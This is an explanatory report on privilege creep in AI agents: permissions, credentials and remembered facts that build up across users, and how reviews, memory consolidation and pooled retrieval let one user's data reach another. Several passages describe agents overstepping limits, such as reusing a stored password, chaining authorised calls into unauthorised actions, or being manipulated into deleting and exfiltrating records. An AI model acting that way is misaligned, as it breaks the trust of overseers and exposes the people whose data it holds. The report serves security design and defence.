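# Privilege creep in AI agents: accumulated permissions, secrets and memories across users

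## What is privilege creep, and what changes when an AI agent holds the access?

Privilege creep is the gradual build-up of access to computer systems beyond what the holder's present work requires. It typically happens when an employee changes jobs. For example, an accounts clerk who moves to sales gets access to the customer database and keeps access to the payment system because nobody removes it. The clerk may need the old access for a few weeks to help a successor, but employers rarely revoke it afterwards, according to TechTarget's *privilege creep*, a reference entry for IT staff. After several moves, one person can hold the access of several jobs, even though each grant was reasonable when it was made.

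The usual remedy is an access review triggered when a person transfers to a new role. Under Tarleton State University's *PS-5*, which adapts a control from the US government's security catalogue, the old manager, the new manager and the system's owner share responsibility for confirming what access the employee still needs and changing the rest.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, and often to a memory, that carries out tasks for people. One agent may work for the accounts department and, minutes later, for sales, so in effect it changes jobs with every request, without a formal transfer. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Immuta's security chief, Michael Scott, argues that agent privilege creep is a different problem from the human kind because an agent may act for several employees with different permissions,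 and may create further agents to handle parts of a task. He offers no figures and works for a software vendor, but his point about several employees holds for any shared agent. Such an agent can also accumulate passwords that users typed into a conversation and facts that it read while working for someone else, neither of which appear in an employee's account settings.

### The vocabulary of access

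Much of the vocabulary goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which described how a computer with many users could keep their information separate. Its glossary defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants access, and which is therefore accountable for how that access is used. A principal may be a person or a program. A permission is the right to perform one kind of action on one resource, so reading a file and writing to it require separate permissions. Revoking a permission means taking it away. A credential, also called a secret, is a password, key or token that proves the right to act in an account.

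Programs have accounts too, called service accounts, and everyone who uses a program often acts through its one account. Saltzer and Schroeder called a principal that several individuals may use a "protection group". Their definition of a principal implies that actions can be traced only as far as the shared account. Scott raises the same problem with agents. If the log records only that a service account opened a sensitive file, the security team cannot tell who authorised the access or why.

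A role is a named bundle of permissions for whoever does a certain job. In an airline example from the 1975 paper, a booking clerk may make and cancel reservations for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding clerk may also print the passenger list for his own flights. The airline might well keep that list from booking clerks so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management. Under role-based access control, a US standard since 2004, administrators attach permissions to roles and assign people to roles, but never attach permissions directly to people. Users can act only through roles they are authorized to take on, and only within the permissions of the role active at that moment. When the accounts clerk moves to sales, the administrator swaps one role for another instead of tracking down dozens of separate permissions. But somebody still has to make the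 swap, and a basic role doesn't include any information about why a particular request was made.

The principle of least privilege is the standard for measuring privilege creep. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted every program and every user to work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The necessary privileges depend on the job, so access that was minimal for one job can be excessive for the next, even if nobody changes a setting. Their main reason for the principle was to limit the damage from accident or error, so it is relevant even when nobody is attacking the agent.

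### What an agent is made of

An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model's context is everything it reads for one call, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and whatever the surrounding software adds. To act, the model writes a request to a tool, such as a mailbox search or a payroll lookup. The surrounding software runs the tool under some account and copies the result into the context.

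The model by itself keeps no record of one conversation for the next, so developers who want continuity add a long-term memory, a store outside the model that holds notes between sessions. When a new request arrives, retrieval software picks out the stored notes that look relevant and adds them to the context. It selects notes by subject, and checks whether the person asking may see them only if somebody built in that check. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about shared mechanisms applies to this kind of memory. They wrote that designers should minimise any mechanism that several users share, because each one is a potential path for information between those users.

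Governments have begun to treat agents' access as a security matter. HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI*, an announcement of joint government guidance, lists privilege creep among the risks. The guidance is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its examples are a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the user who is asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The agencies call this "privilege compromise". The label is confusing because, by their own account, the problem can come from misconfiguration, broad grants or accidentally inherited roles.

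### An office assistant and a salary

For example, an assistant might serve an HR director, a team manager and a contractor at the same company, using one service account and one long-term memory for all three. On Monday the director asks it to draft a letter about a pay rise for an engineer on the manager's team, and tells it the engineer's current salary, 72,000 euros. The IT department gives the service account read access to the HR folder so the assistant can look up earlier letters. The director types in her own password for the payroll system so it can check past rises. The assistant writes the letter, and the memory software saves notes of the session, including the password. On Wednesday the contractor asks the assistant for a cost estimate for a project the engineer will work on.

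The contractor is now the requester, the user whose request the agent is serving. If retrieval puts Monday's note about the salary into the context, that is exposure, which means another person's information has reached the requester's session, whether or not the assistant uses it. If the estimate then quotes the salary, that is disclosure, the release of protected information to someone with no right to it. If the assistant logs in to payroll with the director's password to make the estimate more accurate, that is misuse, an action taken with another person's credential or authority. All of this can happen without the contractor asking for it, and the contractor may not want it.

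### Permissions, credentials and facts

After Monday's work, the assistant still has a permission it can use, a credential it can present and a fact it can repeat. The company would have to remove each in a different way.

If an administrator deletes an agent's permission to read the HR folder, the agent's next attempt to open it will fail, provided that the system checks permissions at every attempt. Saltzer and Schroeder insisted on such checks and distrusted any scheme that saved time by reusing an earlier result. Agent systems do not always do this. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn of systems that check only once, at start-up, and keep relying on that approval after it is out of date.

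Deleting the folder permission doesn't stop the assistant from using the payroll password. When the assistant logs in with it, the payroll system records a login by the director, whose access is valid. Once the director changes the password, every copy of the old one stops working, including copies that nobody knows about.

The company cannot change the engineer's salary just to make the assistant's copy useless, and withdrawing access to the folder or to payroll does not delete the note in memory. The note would also remain if the assistant had read the figure in the folder, because withdrawing a permission does not erase facts the agent has already copied through it. The assistant also needs no separate permission to repeat the salary. It needs access to open a file, but once the figure is in its context, it can include the figure in an ordinary reply.

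Ordinary software has no close match for this. A payroll report reads salaries from the database each time it runs, so if it loses permission, the next report won't include them. Ordinary programs also make copies, in caches, backups and exported spreadsheets, and these outlive permissions and cause leaks. But a backup holds the salary in a known field at a location that an administrator can list, and a backup program does not bring up the figure when a contractor asks about project costs. An agent's memory may hold it in free text, perhaps in a summary with other matters, and retrieval is designed to bring it up when the subject returns.

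An agent is more like an HR employee who moves to sales and still remembers what people earn. Employers rely on her discretion and the threat of dismissal to keep her quiet. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed how computer systems could control information after its release, under the heading "Putting strings on information". Their example was a taxpayer who gives income details to a tax adviser and wants to stop him from passing them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. In 1975 they found that few systems had such controls and that the mechanisms were incomplete. One system they cite, ADEPT, tracked the classification of all the data that went into a file and labelled the output with the highest classification among them. In the office assistant, that rule would protect the salary, but any document that drew on Monday's note, even just for the engineer's job title, would also be treated as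 an HR secret.

### The confused deputy

Programs that work for more than one party caused access problems long before language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper by Hardy, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

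In Hardy's view, the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when Tymshare added the licence. The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence for its home directory, and it could not specify which one it was using for which file. A program that mistakenly uses one party's authority on behalf of another is called a confused deputy. Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy favoured capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that both identify a resource and authorise its use. The customer gives the compiler a ticket for the output file, and the compiler uses only that ticket to write the output. A customer without a ticket for the billing file therefore cannot direct the output there.

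The office assistant is in a worse position than the compiler. On Wednesday it takes instructions from the contractor, but it can use the service account's access to the HR folder and the director's password for payroll. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hostile version of the confused deputy, in which a user with few privileges manipulates an agent with many. Hardy doesn't say whether his user meant harm, and the problem arises either way. His remedy would solve only part of it here. If the assistant could use only the tickets that came with the contractor's request, it couldn't open the HR folder or payroll. It could still reveal the salary, because the model needs no ticket to repeat text that is already in its context.

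### Contextual integrity

Someone has to decide which facts the assistant may tell to whom, and a list of secret facts will not settle it. The engineer's salary belongs in the director's letter and may well belong in the manager's budget. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, wrote about surveillance in public places, but her account offers a way to think about such cases. On her account, privacy depends on the norms of the setting, and both gathering information and passing it on have to fit those norms. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a physician, who may describe a patient's symptoms or family history to another doctor to help with a diagnosis but may not give the patient's name. Nissenbaum (2007) notes that professional rules of confidentiality in law and medicine embodied the idea well before it had a label.

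This kind of analysis describes a flow of information by the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, the kind of information and the terms on which it passes. Between Monday and Wednesday, the engineer and the salary stay the same, but the recipient changes from the assistant writing the director's letter to an outside contractor, and the director's terms (use this for the letter) are lost. *The danger of contextual integrity*, though critical of the theory, credits it with explaining how people can keep a privacy interest in something after telling it to a trusted third party, and calls it possibly the dominant theory of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science. That interest is at issue with a shared agent, because the director did not tell everyone else who uses the assistant when she told the assistant.

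Sharing information can also violate contextual integrity even when permissions allow it. The manager may be allowed to read the engineer's salary, but it would still be wrong for the assistant to mention it in the manager's message to the whole team. Such norms are harder to apply than permissions, which an access-control system can look up. Most offices have never written down their norms about who mentions what to whom, so a designer has to turn them into rules or leave the model to infer them.

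### How creep differs from attacks

Privilege escalation happens when someone exploits a bug, a design flaw or a configuration mistake to gain access that a system's owners never meant to give. It may run upwards, as when an ordinary bank customer reaches the administrator's pages, or sideways, as when one customer opens another's account. The contractor who receives the salary information gets much the same result as a sideways attacker, but without exploiting anything. There may be no bug to patch, since the folder access, the memory and the retrieval all worked as the company had set them up.

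In memory poisoning, an attacker plants a false statement or a hidden instruction in an agent's memory so that the agent acts on it later. Monday's note is different because it is accurate and the director supplied its contents in good faith. The harm comes from who receives it, so even a filter that caught every planted instruction would let the salary through.

Privilege creep makes attacks worse. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's access. The attacker uses the agent's trusted identity to alter contracts and approve payments, so the logs look normal.

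## Why do an agent's permissions grow, and why do reviews miss it?

Most agents gain their access gradually, over months. People usually add more because the agent has just failed at part of a task they need to finish.

### How the access builds up

Excess permissions often start with the agent's account. A company that runs one agent for many employees tends to give it a single service account, with enough access for whichever employee needs the most. If the HR director needs payroll history, the account can read it even when the agent is working for a contractor. An article in The Hacker News by Wing Security, which sells monitoring tools for such agents, describes these accounts as often long-lived and broader than any single user would need, because companies want the agent to handle every request smoothly.

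In the article's example, a company of about 1,000 people gives a marketing agent broad access to customer data. John, a new hire with deliberately narrow permissions, asks the agent to analyse why customers are leaving. It returns sensitive details about particular customers that he could not have opened himself. Letting a junior employee query an account with broad access is a misconfiguration, though Wing does not consider it one. A reviewer would miss it only by checking John's settings and the agent's settings separately.

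Agents that employees build for themselves start with more access than they need, because the fastest way to connect one to a mailbox or a database is for the builder to log in, which lets the agent do whatever the builder can. This gives nobody new access while the builder is the only user, but if the builder shares the agent with colleagues, they all work with the builder's permissions. In his interview with Help Net Security, Scott says he first wants to know whether an agent has its own identity or runs on a user's. He would withhold some permissions even from an agent that serves only one person, because it may reach a result in a way that nobody considered when granting the access.

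Microsoft, which sells identity-management software, warns in its advice on least privilege for agents that teams grant owner or administrator roles to get a pilot moving and never narrow them once the workflow works. Permissions also grow when an agent is given more to do. In another Microsoft scenario, a team gives an agent a broad read-only role because it only has to find faults. When the team later wants it to fix them too, somebody grants a role that is wider than the fixes require instead of designing a new one. Microsoft gives no counts for either pattern, so both are a vendor's impressions of its customers.

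Temporary grants can also become permanent unnoticed. Suppose an administrator gives the office assistant write access to payroll for one weekend so that it can move old records to a new system. She has to remember to revoke it on Monday, and nothing stops working if she forgets. Microsoft says that temporary access without an expiry mechanism "becomes permanent access in practice". Most permission growth happens for the same reason. Users complain within minutes when an agent fails because it has too little access, but too much access causes no failure for them to report.

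Users can also extend an agent's authority without changing its settings. The HR director might tell the assistant that, just this once, it may send a letter without showing her the draft. If the memory software saves that as "the director does not need to see drafts", the exception becomes a standing rule. An administrator won't find that rule in any permission list.

New connections add up in a similar way. Microsoft describes an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection looks low-risk to whoever approves it, but together they let the agent match information across all four systems and take actions that nobody authorised as a whole.

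Finally, an agent may hand part of a task to another agent, and the simplest way to build this is to pass along the same credential. Scott argues that the receiving agent should get only the access its part requires, and only while the work lasts. OWASP (2025), a foundation known for its lists of common software risks, drew on more than 100 experts to list the top ten agent risks, and the third is "identity and privilege abuse". *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) illustrates it with leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, includes privileges inherited without limits and "memory-based privilege retention" in its account of the entry.

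A credential can reach an agent that has no use for it without anyone stealing it. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, explains that agents often reuse credentials that happen to be in their context, their memory or a tool's reply, even when nobody meant to forward them. In his example, a programming assistant holds a powerful token for GitHub, a service that stores source code, to manage repository settings. During a handover, the token passes to a coordinating agent that should have few privileges. An attacker then sends that agent a request, and it uses the token to delete a private repository or make it public. The coordinating agent has the token before the attacker gets involved, so a badly worded request from an ordinary user might do the same damage.

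### How much unused access is there to inherit?

An agent that takes over an employee's permissions also takes over the ones the employee never uses. Oso and Cyera, which sell access-control and data-security products, tried to measure how many there are. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions over 90 days, and its headline finding is that 96% of the permissions went unused. It also reports that in most applications only 4 in 100 workers did anything during those 90 days, which gives the same 96% for a different measure. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) has a headline about permissions, but its first finding is about workers, and it adds that the other 96 in 100 never opened the system. Oso's press release, *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026), gives only the figure for permissions.

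These figures measure different things and are hard to reconcile. Oso and Cyera agree that active workers used 17% of their permissions. If everybody held the same number of permissions, 4% of workers using 17% each would use about 0.7% of all permissions (0.04 × 0.17), well short of 4%. To reach 4%, the active workers would have to hold about 24% of all permissions, roughly six times their share of the workforce. That is possible, since the people who use a system most may also have the most access to it. Alternatively, the figure for workers may describe a typical application, while the figure for permissions describes the whole pool. Neither figure supports a third version of the claim, that 96% of employees fail to use all the access they have.

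Cyera's wording is also confusing where it reports that 13% of the workforce can reach regulated data, such as health records, and that 31% can modify or delete "it". This would mean that more people can delete the data than can reach it. Oso applies the 31% to sensitive data, which may well be a broader category.

Even the permission figure is weaker evidence about agents than Oso and Cyera suggest. Their sample consists of companies that already pay for tools to manage access, as Oso acknowledges. A permission unused for 90 days may still be necessary, for instance for closing the annual accounts, so Cyera is too confident that companies can revoke unused access without anyone noticing. The study also measured people, so Oso is inferring that agents will use whatever permissions they inherit. An agent writing a project estimate has no obvious reason to open every file it can. The report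 labels its comparison between a human team and an agent that reads every record in seconds as illustrative.

The Salesforce part of the study is more useful for understanding creep. Salesforce, which makes a widely used customer database, advises giving users a minimal profile and adding specific permissions on top. The companies in the study mostly put large bundles of permissions into profiles instead, and added more as new workflows and integrations came along. In many companies, around 5% of users had administrator rights, but in some nearly 30% did. An agent that runs on one of those accounts starts with years of accumulated access.

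A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, is more directly about agents, but it is better evidence of poor visibility than of how often agents exceed their permissions. Just 16% of respondents had high confidence that they could detect threats specific to agents. Only 8% said that AI agents never exceed their intended permissions, and the Alliance concludes that violations are now routine. But people who cannot reliably detect violations cannot reliably count them, and a respondent who doesn't know whether violations occur cannot honestly answer "never".

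### Seven necessary paths and fourteen others

Even if a company removed every unused permission, its agent could still have too much access. Suppose the office assistant has three jobs, and each requires it to read from a few sources and send through one channel.

| Task | Reads | Sends through | Paths needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay letters | HR folder, payroll | HR mailbox | 2 |
| Project estimates | project plans, contractor rates | workspace that contractors can see | 2 |
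| Customer replies | customer records, orders, invoices | email to customers | 3 |

A read-to-send path is a route by which information from one source can leave through one channel. The three tasks need 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 of these paths, and three separate agents, each with only the permissions for its own task, would have exactly those seven. A single agent that does all three tasks has seven read permissions and three send permissions. It can send information from any of its sources through any of its channels, so it has 7 × 3 = 21 paths. No task needs the other 14, which include one from payroll to the workspace that contractors can see and one from payroll to customers' inboxes.

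Both arrangements use the same ten permissions, and each permission is necessary for some task. An auditor looking for unused access would find none.

In general, if task *i* needs *rᵢ* sources and *sᵢ* channels, and no two tasks share any, the tasks need Σ*rᵢsᵢ* paths, but an agent that does them all has (Σ*rᵢ*)(Σ*sᵢ*). For *n* tasks of equal size, the agent has *n* times as many paths as it needs. Adding a fourth task with two sources and one channel raises the number of paths needed from 7 to 9 and the number the agent has from 21 to 36, so three justified permissions create 13 more surplus paths. Oso advises companies to connect agents to one new system at a time and watch the results before adding the next. This helps catch faults, but controlling the surplus also requires someone to compare each new connection with everything the agent already has.

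Counting surplus paths is an imperfect measure of danger, because many of them are harmless and a serious leak can use a necessary one. For example, the assistant might send the right kind of pay letter to the wrong employee. Splitting the agent in three helps only if the parts keep separate memories. If the pay agent saves a salary in a shared store and the estimates agent retrieves it, payroll data can again reach the contractors' workspace.

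An agent that follows one of the 14 surplus paths commits what is sometimes called semantic privilege escalation. Unlike in ordinary privilege escalation, the agent has permission for every call it makes, but the sequence of calls goes beyond what anyone authorised. The payroll system confirms that the assistant may read payroll, and the workspace confirms that it may post, but neither system has the information needed to block the combination.

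In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviews 116 papers and identifies one way attacks on agents differ from attacks on plain language models, in that the harm comes from combining authorised actions, none of which need be harmful alone. Chu also argues that a defence at one component cannot detect an attack that goes through another. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a tool that accepts instructions such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker gets the agent to treat valid records as old, so it deletes them and then emails the summary and the data outside the company, with every step staying within policy. Both writers discuss attackers, but the office assistant could post the salary without one, simply because the figure is relevant to the estimate.

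Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) raise the same difficulty, but do not yet resolve it, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They ask how to judge how sensitive data is once an agent has combined it from several sources, and how to tell whether the user may see the combined answer. The permissions on the separate sources are not enough to decide this. A manager who may see each engineer's project hours and each project's total wage bill might still have no right to see the hourly rates that an agent could work out from them.

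### Is this a new problem?

Security professionals disagree about how much of this is new. In an early version of Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), Mark Hillick, the security chief of the financial technology company Brex and an Oso customer, calls authorisation for agents the same problem that security has dealt with for decades, "just massively accelerated". The later version instead quotes him warning against assuming that "yesterday's identity model will hold". Scott argues that agents pose a different problem, mainly because they are unpredictable and lead to access decisions that nobody anticipated at deployment.

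Hillick's first statement fits the causes of permission growth well. IT departments had shared accounts, pilot projects with administrator rights and forgotten temporary access long before they had agents. Speed makes these problems worse but doesn't change their nature.

It fits the surplus paths less well. An ordinary program with the same ten permissions would also have 21 possible paths, but its programmers decided in advance which sources feed which channels. If the code sends payroll data only to the HR mailbox, the other paths from payroll stay unused, and a reviewer can confirm that by reading the code. An agent's model determines the sequence of steps as it runs, so all 21 paths are open. Companies could give ordinary software broad permissions without much harm because the code also limited what the software did, and much of that limit is missing with an agent.

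Booth and colleagues leave open how AI agents differ from other software agents, and how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Their planned project would still apply existing standards such as OAuth, a common way to give software limited access through tokens. They seem to expect many existing methods to work for AI agents, and those methods probably will address the causes of permission growth that predate AI agents.

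### Why reviews miss it

In an ordinary access review, managers go through a list of accounts and their permissions, and confirm or remove each permission. At John's company, the list would show that John has no access to customer records and that the marketing agent does. A manager could reasonably approve both entries, because the list doesn't show that John can ask the agent for those records.

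To capture that fact, a reviewer would have to work out each user's reach, meaning the user's own permissions, those of every agent the user can instruct, and those of every further agent that those agents can call. If 200 people can use an agent, approving one permission for it can extend the reach of all 200. Reach is an upper limit, since the software around the agent may check the requester's rights before the agent acts. But if only the agent's instructions prevent access, reviewers should count that access as available. Microsoft warns against relying on prompts, or on assurances that the agent will only do a certain thing, where a hard limit is necessary.

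Logs could reveal what the list leaves out if they recorded who made each request, but often they record only the agent's account, as both Scott and The Hacker News describe. Microsoft traces this gap to teams never clearly deciding whether the agent acts under its own identity, the user's, or some mixture. If several agents share one secret, the log cannot show which agent acted. Some teams keep only the model's replies, which Microsoft considers useless for an investigation because the tool calls behind them are missing.

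Microsoft's remedy is to log, for every action, the agent, the role it used, the resource, the time and the user it acted for, plus a shared identifier that links entries across systems. With such a log, a reviewer would see John's request next to the customer records the agent opened in response. The log would help much less with the office assistant. On Monday, it would show the HR director reading payroll through the assistant, which she is allowed to do. On Wednesday, the assistant quotes the salary to the contractor from memory, so there is no payroll access to log. A reviewer would see nothing unusual on either day unless the software also logged which notes the assistant retrieved and whose work they came from.

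Reviews of employees' access also depend on events that agents don't have. Personnel systems record when employees arrive, transfer or leave, which prompts someone to check the access of these "joiners, movers and leavers". An agent has no personnel record, so a team may move it from drafting letters to approving payments by editing its instructions, and nobody is notified. If the agent's builder leaves and it ran on the builder's account, it stops working and somebody hurriedly finds it another account. If it runs on a service account, it carries on, but no one looks after that account any more. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 15% of respondents said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner, and 54% reported having up to 100 unsanctioned agents.

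Reviews are also slow. If a company reviews access every 90 days and a bad grant is equally likely on any day, the grant lasts 45 days on average before a review. An agent that handles 100 requests a day will have handled 4,500 by then. Users also change teams, administrators reclassify folders and developers connect new tools, so even an accurate review is soon out of date. The standards that Booth and colleagues are considering include Next Generation Access Control, which lets an event trigger a policy change, so connecting a new tool could set off a check the same day. They also ask whether authorisation policies can change with an agent's situation at all, so they evidently don't consider the problem solved.

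Testing before launch doesn't make up for what reviews miss, at least for attacks. Chu surveyed work up to April 2026 and found that none of the benchmarks included evaluated threats that build up over several sessions. No second person checked Chu's classification of the papers, but the result is plausible, because a test that starts each session with an empty memory can't show what would accumulate there over a year of use.

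### What an adequate review would check

NIST has no finished guidance on this. Its concept paper is mostly questions, and the proposed project covers agents inside an enterprise, leaving external agents from untrusted sources for later. The concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November 2026 talk on what NIST learned from them and how they shaped the project. For now, companies have to assemble their own review. Microsoft's advice covers much of it, but Microsoft reports no results from companies that have followed the advice.

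An agent first needs a named owner and a written purpose, because nobody can judge whether its access is excessive without knowing what the access is for. The purpose has to be narrow enough to rule out some permissions. "Supports the HR team" would justify almost any permission, while "drafts pay letters for the HR director" excludes the customer database. If the team later gives the agent different work, the owner should have to seek approval again, which would give the agent something like a mover event.

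The reviewer can then compare what the agent may do with what it has done. Oso separates two measures of this. Permission usage measures whether someone has used a type of access, so a person who may read documents has used 100% of that permission after reading one. Resource access measures how many of the available items the person has opened, so someone who opens 10 of 500 sales records has reached 2% of them. An agent can therefore score well on permission usage and still have access to hundreds of records it doesn't need. Neither measure would detect the 14 surplus paths, which is why Microsoft also recommends tools that analyse permissions in combination. A reviewer without such a tool could at least list the agent's most sensitive sources beside its most public channels.

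Every grant above the agent's basic role should have an end date, so that access expires even if nobody remembers to remove it. Microsoft suggests giving the agent a stable identity and short-lived extra privileges that expire when a workflow ends. It also recommends that companies practice revoking access by disabling the agent, replacing its credentials and confirming that the old ones no longer work. A company that has never tried this may discover during an incident that other agents depend on the same token.

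Reviewers should also list everyone who can instruct the agent, directly or through other agents, and compare that list with the most sensitive thing the agent can read. If a contractor can instruct an agent that reads payroll data, either the contractor has to lose access to the agent, the agent has to lose access to payroll, or the software has to check the requester's rights on every call.

Someone also has to search the stored notes, configuration files and logs for passwords and tokens. Many have a recognisable format, so automatic searching is practical, although it could miss a password that is an ordinary word. The owner of each account should then replace any passwords or tokens found.

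Remembered facts are much harder to review. A salary in the middle of a summary has no standard format, and whether it is out of place depends on who may retrieve it. Removing it from the reach of people who have lost access to the original is a separate problem. Inspection is also risky because an IT reviewer who opens the assistant's memory to look for misplaced secrets will read notes from the HR director's, the manager's and the contractor's sessions. The company would have to either let people inspect only the notes from their own sessions or give one more person access to everything.

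## How does information from one user stay in an agent and reach another?

The engineer's salary passes through several pieces of software between the HR director's message on Monday and the contractor's estimate on Wednesday. Each copies or rewrites the figure and can drop the details that mark it as confidential, such as who supplied it and what it was for.

### From a remark to a stored note

When the director types the salary, the messaging system has a record of everyone in the conversation, including her. No later step will have better evidence of who may know the figure. If the software saves only the text, a later check can only be based on inference about who may see it. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) proposes attaching the list of people present to each item when the software stores it.

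The message then enters the context as ordinary text, and so does any condition the director adds, such as "use this only for the letter". In a long session, the software makes room by compaction, in which a model rewrites the earlier conversation in fewer words. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests in which compaction kept, on average, only 17% of users' stated constraints. Copying the constraints out in a separate pass and pinning them in the context preserved most of them. The tests covered constraints in general, so privacy conditions might be kept more or less often than that. Still, by the end of a long Monday session, the context could easily contain the salary without the condition.

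Next, the memory software selects what to save. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit that ran 732 conversations with each of five commercial agents, found that they store many kinds of personal details, including health and family relationships. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) attributes the problem to the basic design, in which an agent saves whatever improves its work and has no mechanism for separating what is safe to share from what is sensitive to one user. The salary is useful for writing pay letters, so the software saves it. A check at this point could block the storage of salaries, or allow it only with an owner and a purpose attached.

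Many memory products save short "facts" extracted from a conversation instead of the conversation itself. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) shows that extraction can turn a casual, hedged remark into a confident, dated statement. If the director says "I think she's on about 72,000, but keep that to yourself", the stored fact may be "Salary: 72,000 euros", which omits both the doubt and the request for secrecy. A link from the fact to the original message would let software that uses the fact later recover both.

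### What merging does to ownership

As notes on the same subject pile up, the memory software merges them, which is called consolidation. Suppose it combines Monday's note with one from the manager's session and produces "The engineer leads the migration project and earns 72,000 euros." The manager supplied the first half and the director the second, so if the software can record only one owner, half of the note will be misattributed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, counts 128 works on consolidation and describes it as comparatively well covered. But it also describes consolidation as the stage where systems most often silently lose provenance (the record of where an item came from) or let an item spread beyond its original scope.

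Sometimes the cause is an ordinary programming fault. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports that an early merging step in one memory product rebuilt each merged item's record from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped all others, including a tag that another team relied on. A field listing permitted readers would have been dropped too. The developers now have an automatic test that fails if merging loses the count of earlier items supporting each lesson, and a similar test could protect ownership fields.

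The model that writes the merged note can also drop restrictions. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven consolidation methods, based on widely used memory systems, with each of seven language models. The claim and the later task stayed the same, and only the source's authority varied. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the researchers saw consolidation keep the claim but erase the limits on its use. This is not a leak rate, because they studied whether a remark may later serve as an established fact or a standing instruction, not who may read it, but a summary can just as easily leave out a restriction such as "for HR only".

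Merging also makes it harder to tell which notes a remark has influenced. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes LinEra, a system that treats every message the model could see while writing a note as a source of that note. In a test on ten conversations, deleting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the notes when the model had summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it had worked through four messages at a time. The first figure overstates real influence, because a message counts as a source even if nothing from it reached the note. But a system that has to be certain a remark is gone must delete every note that might contain it, so far fewer notes are lost when the model works through a few messages at a time.

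### One fact, several copies

To make a note searchable, the software usually computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the text is about. It may also add the fact to a graph that links people with projects. Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *MemLeak* that a single fact can be stored as a text entry, an embedding, several graph links and further facts derived from it, and that most systems don't record that these came from the same source. An ownership label on the text entry therefore protects the embedding, graph links and derived facts only if the software applies the label to them too.

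Related notes can also preserve a fact after someone deletes it. Wang and Zhang tested this with 113 invented people, each with 20 facts. In systems that really remove stored text, direct questions recovered fewer than 1% of the deleted facts, but 18.3% could be recovered from related text that the systems had kept. If the assistant deletes the salary of 72,000 euros but keeps a note that a 5% rise is worth 3,600 euros, anyone who reads the note can work out the salary. These experiments involved only one user's data at a time, so they show how facts stay in an agent but not how they reach other people. *FORGETMENOT* found some leakage after deletion in all five commercial agents it tested, though complete deletion reduced it substantially.

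### How the note reaches the contractor

On Wednesday the memory software computes an embedding of the contractor's request and compares it with those of the stored notes. A common measure, which *Who Remembers What?* (2026) uses, is cosine similarity:

sim(*q*, *m*) = (*q* · *m*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*m*‖)

Here *q* is the embedding of the request and *m* is the embedding of a note. The result is high when the two embeddings point in nearly the same direction, which roughly means that the texts are about the same thing. The formula doesn't include who is asking. The contractor wants to know what the engineer's work will cost, and a note about her pay is highly relevant to that, so a better search engine makes the leak more likely. The system in *Who Remembers What?* limits the search to the notes available to a particular pairing of user and agent before ranking them.

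Without that first step, retrieval is pooled: one search covers every user's notes. A separate 2026 study by Mudgal and colleagues, also called MemLeak, traced disclosure between users to pooled retrieval. According to Lin and colleagues, its experiments on synthetic users showed that any of three measures can prevent this disclosure: dividing the store between users, filtering by the owner recorded with each note, or checking the ownership of search results. But all three depend on correct ownership information, and a merged note may have lost that information or may have two owners.

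Commercial products separate their users' memories. An appendix to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes how ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to one account. Mem0, a memory product for developers, keeps all memories in the same physical storage and filters them by user, agent, session and application. A company can remove this separation without noticing. If the director, the manager and the contractor all use the office assistant through one account, and the software passes that account's identifier to the memory, even a correctly working filter treats all three as the same user and returns the salary to the contractor.

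Every way of accessing the memory store also needs a scope check. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), in which developers test their own service, reports that looking up a record by its number skipped this check, a flaw they have since fixed. In the same tests, one kind of key, which was meant to have access to the whole customer account, returned all 164 records from outside the intended scope.

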